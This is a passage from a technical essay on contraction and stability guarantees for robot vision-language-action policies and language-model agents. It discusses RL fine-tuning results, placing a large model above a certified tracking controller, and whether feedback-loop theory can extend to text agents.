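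With PPO, this raised OpenVLA's average success under shift from 81.9% to 88.1%, and the policy reached 90% success on the training tasks in about a third of the steps. On a real arm, a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations succeeded in 36 of 90 runs with a moved object, arm or box, up from 15.

If every action's long-run reward were within δ of the best possible, the total discounted reward would be within δ/(1 − γ) of the optimum. The penalty does not ensure this, because it does not derive the width of the distribution from the task's actual tolerance. It also shapes the distribution in each state separately, without limiting how fast the preferred action changes between neighbouring states. The measured success rates therefore do not establish a bound on trajectories.

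Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with low-rank updates largely prevented forgetting, without any special method to preserve old skills. The table shows results for one group of LIBERO tasks. The middle column gives the average success rate (%) across all tasks in the sequence after the last round of training. The last column gives the average drop in success rate on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

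| Fine-tuning method | Final success | Loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, low rank | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| The same with weight merging | 66.0 | 2.9 |
| Demonstrations instead of rewards | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| A small network instead of OpenVLA-OFT | 13.1 | 11.4 |

Hu and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning reweights actions the policy already tries, so the policy's behaviour changes gradually, whereas training on a demonstration can force it towards actions it almost never took. Low-rank updates also prevented a few layers from changing much more than the rest. Weight merging did worse in this study than in Yadav and colleagues' experiments because it slowed learning of the new tasks.

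Low-rank updates alone are not a reliable remedy. When Zhang and Bisk used them with demonstrations, success on the training tasks was 8.1 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues measured retention and success, and their explanation is about action probabilities in the states the policy visits. Small changes in those probabilities can still destroy contraction, as they can under a KL limit.

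### A large model above a certified controller

In a layered design, the large model outputs only a reference, such as a target position for the gripper, and a small controller with a contraction certificate tracks it. This requires no proof about the large model's internal workings. It is the best available compromise between broad skills and proof, because fine-tuning the large model leaves the certified controller unchanged.

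For example, suppose the lower loop is dx/dt = −2(x − r), with distances in metres and time in seconds, and the large model updates the reference r every half second. Between updates, the tracking error shrinks to e⁻¹ (about 0.37) of its starting value. If software prevents r from moving more than 5 centimetres per update, an error that starts small never exceeds 5 / (1 − 0.37), or about 7.9 centimetres. If the software also keeps r inside a box, the gripper stays within 7.9 centimetres of that box, whatever the large model outputs. A disturbance of size d adds at most d/2 to the error.

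On a real robot, the reference trajectories must also be feasible, and the whole tube around them must stay inside the certified region. A planner or filter therefore has to convert the large model's targets into feasible trajectories and reject any it cannot convert.

The certificate does not show that the reference is safe or wanted. A path through someone's hand can meet every condition above unless another system detects the hand and rules out the path. A model with instruction blindness can wrongly send the gripper to the cream cheese, and the controller will track that path accurately.

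The large model also creates an outer feedback loop, because it chooses r from images of the current state. Suppose it overcorrects and sets r = −3x at each update. Without the limits on r, x would change by a factor of 0.37 − 3 × 0.63, or about −1.5, every half second, so the gripper would swing from side to side with growing amplitude. The limits on r bound these swings but do not necessarily end them. Fine-tuning can introduce this behaviour even though the lower loop still contracts.

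Parts of the layered design are already in use. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the large model sets the pose of the gripper instead of controlling each joint. Other systems add a planner above the vision-language-action model. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* describes one reasoning model that plans and coordinates tasks and another model that produces the motor control. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a planner interprets the instruction first, so changes in wording never reach the part that generates movements. The same policy fell to 9.8% when the camera was moved, which shows that a planner does not protect the layer below it from changes in the images.

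Connecting a large model to a certified controller, such as the verified drone policy of Harapanahalli and colleagues, would require the limits on references described above. The controller's error bounds are also still too loose for most precise work.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent also works in a feedback loop, in which it writes text or calls a tool, receives the result and continues. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) models one such loop as a controlled system. The plant is a frozen vision-language-action model together with the robot and its surroundings. The control input is the instruction, which a language model updates as the scene changes. In one test, a person took back a cube that the robot had placed correctly. With the original instruction, the robot then put it in the wrong basket, but with an updated instruction it recovered.

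New instructions can also make things worse, so Jeong and colleagues train a network to predict whether a new instruction will help. They use conformal prediction to set the threshold for intervening, with the aim that the system intervenes in at most 10% of cases where new instructions would do harm. In simulation, this share fell from 38.9% to 9.3%, and overall success rose from 75.0% to 76.0%. Like other conformal guarantees, this one requires exchangeability. It limits harmful interventions but does not bound the robot's trajectories.

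For agents that work with text, tools and users, the state would have to include the conversation so far, any files and databases the agent can change, and what the user knows and wants. A plant model would have to predict how the agent's output changes all of these. Developers can compute a language model's next-token probabilities exactly and simulate some tools, but they have no comparable model of a user.

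The theory applies best when the task has a measurable error. Suppose a coding agent fixes 60% of the failing tests in each round and breaks two others. The number of failures then changes from n to 0.4n + 2. If two runs start with 50 and 10 failures, the gap between them shrinks from 40 to 16, 6.4 and then 2.56, and both runs settle near 3.3 failures. This is contraction with a constant disturbance, and a developer can estimate the 0.4 and the 2 from test runs. But the number of failures doesn't fully describe the state of the program. Two programs with three failing tests each may need very different repairs, so the factor of 0.4 may not hold for the next program.

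A useful distance between arbitrary texts is hard to choose. Adding "not" changes an instruction by one word but can reverse its meaning, while two paraphrases may share hardly any words. To define a distance based on meaning, one would need to predict which differences will affect later actions.

Random sampling guarantees a form of contraction, but the guarantee can be too weak to use. Suppose a language model has no tools and reads only its last 1,000 tokens, and its next-token probabilities for any two contexts overlap by at least 90%. Two runs can then share their random choices so that they pick the same token with a probability of at least 0.9 at every step. Their contexts become identical after 1,000 matching tokens in a row. The probability that this happens in the next 1,000 steps is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

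Full contraction would also be undesirable, as in the task with two bins. An agent should recover from a typing error or a failed tool call but keep following the original request. A useful metric would have to measure the effects of errors but exclude differences in the request, and in open-ended text it is often unclear whether a difference comes from an error or from the request.
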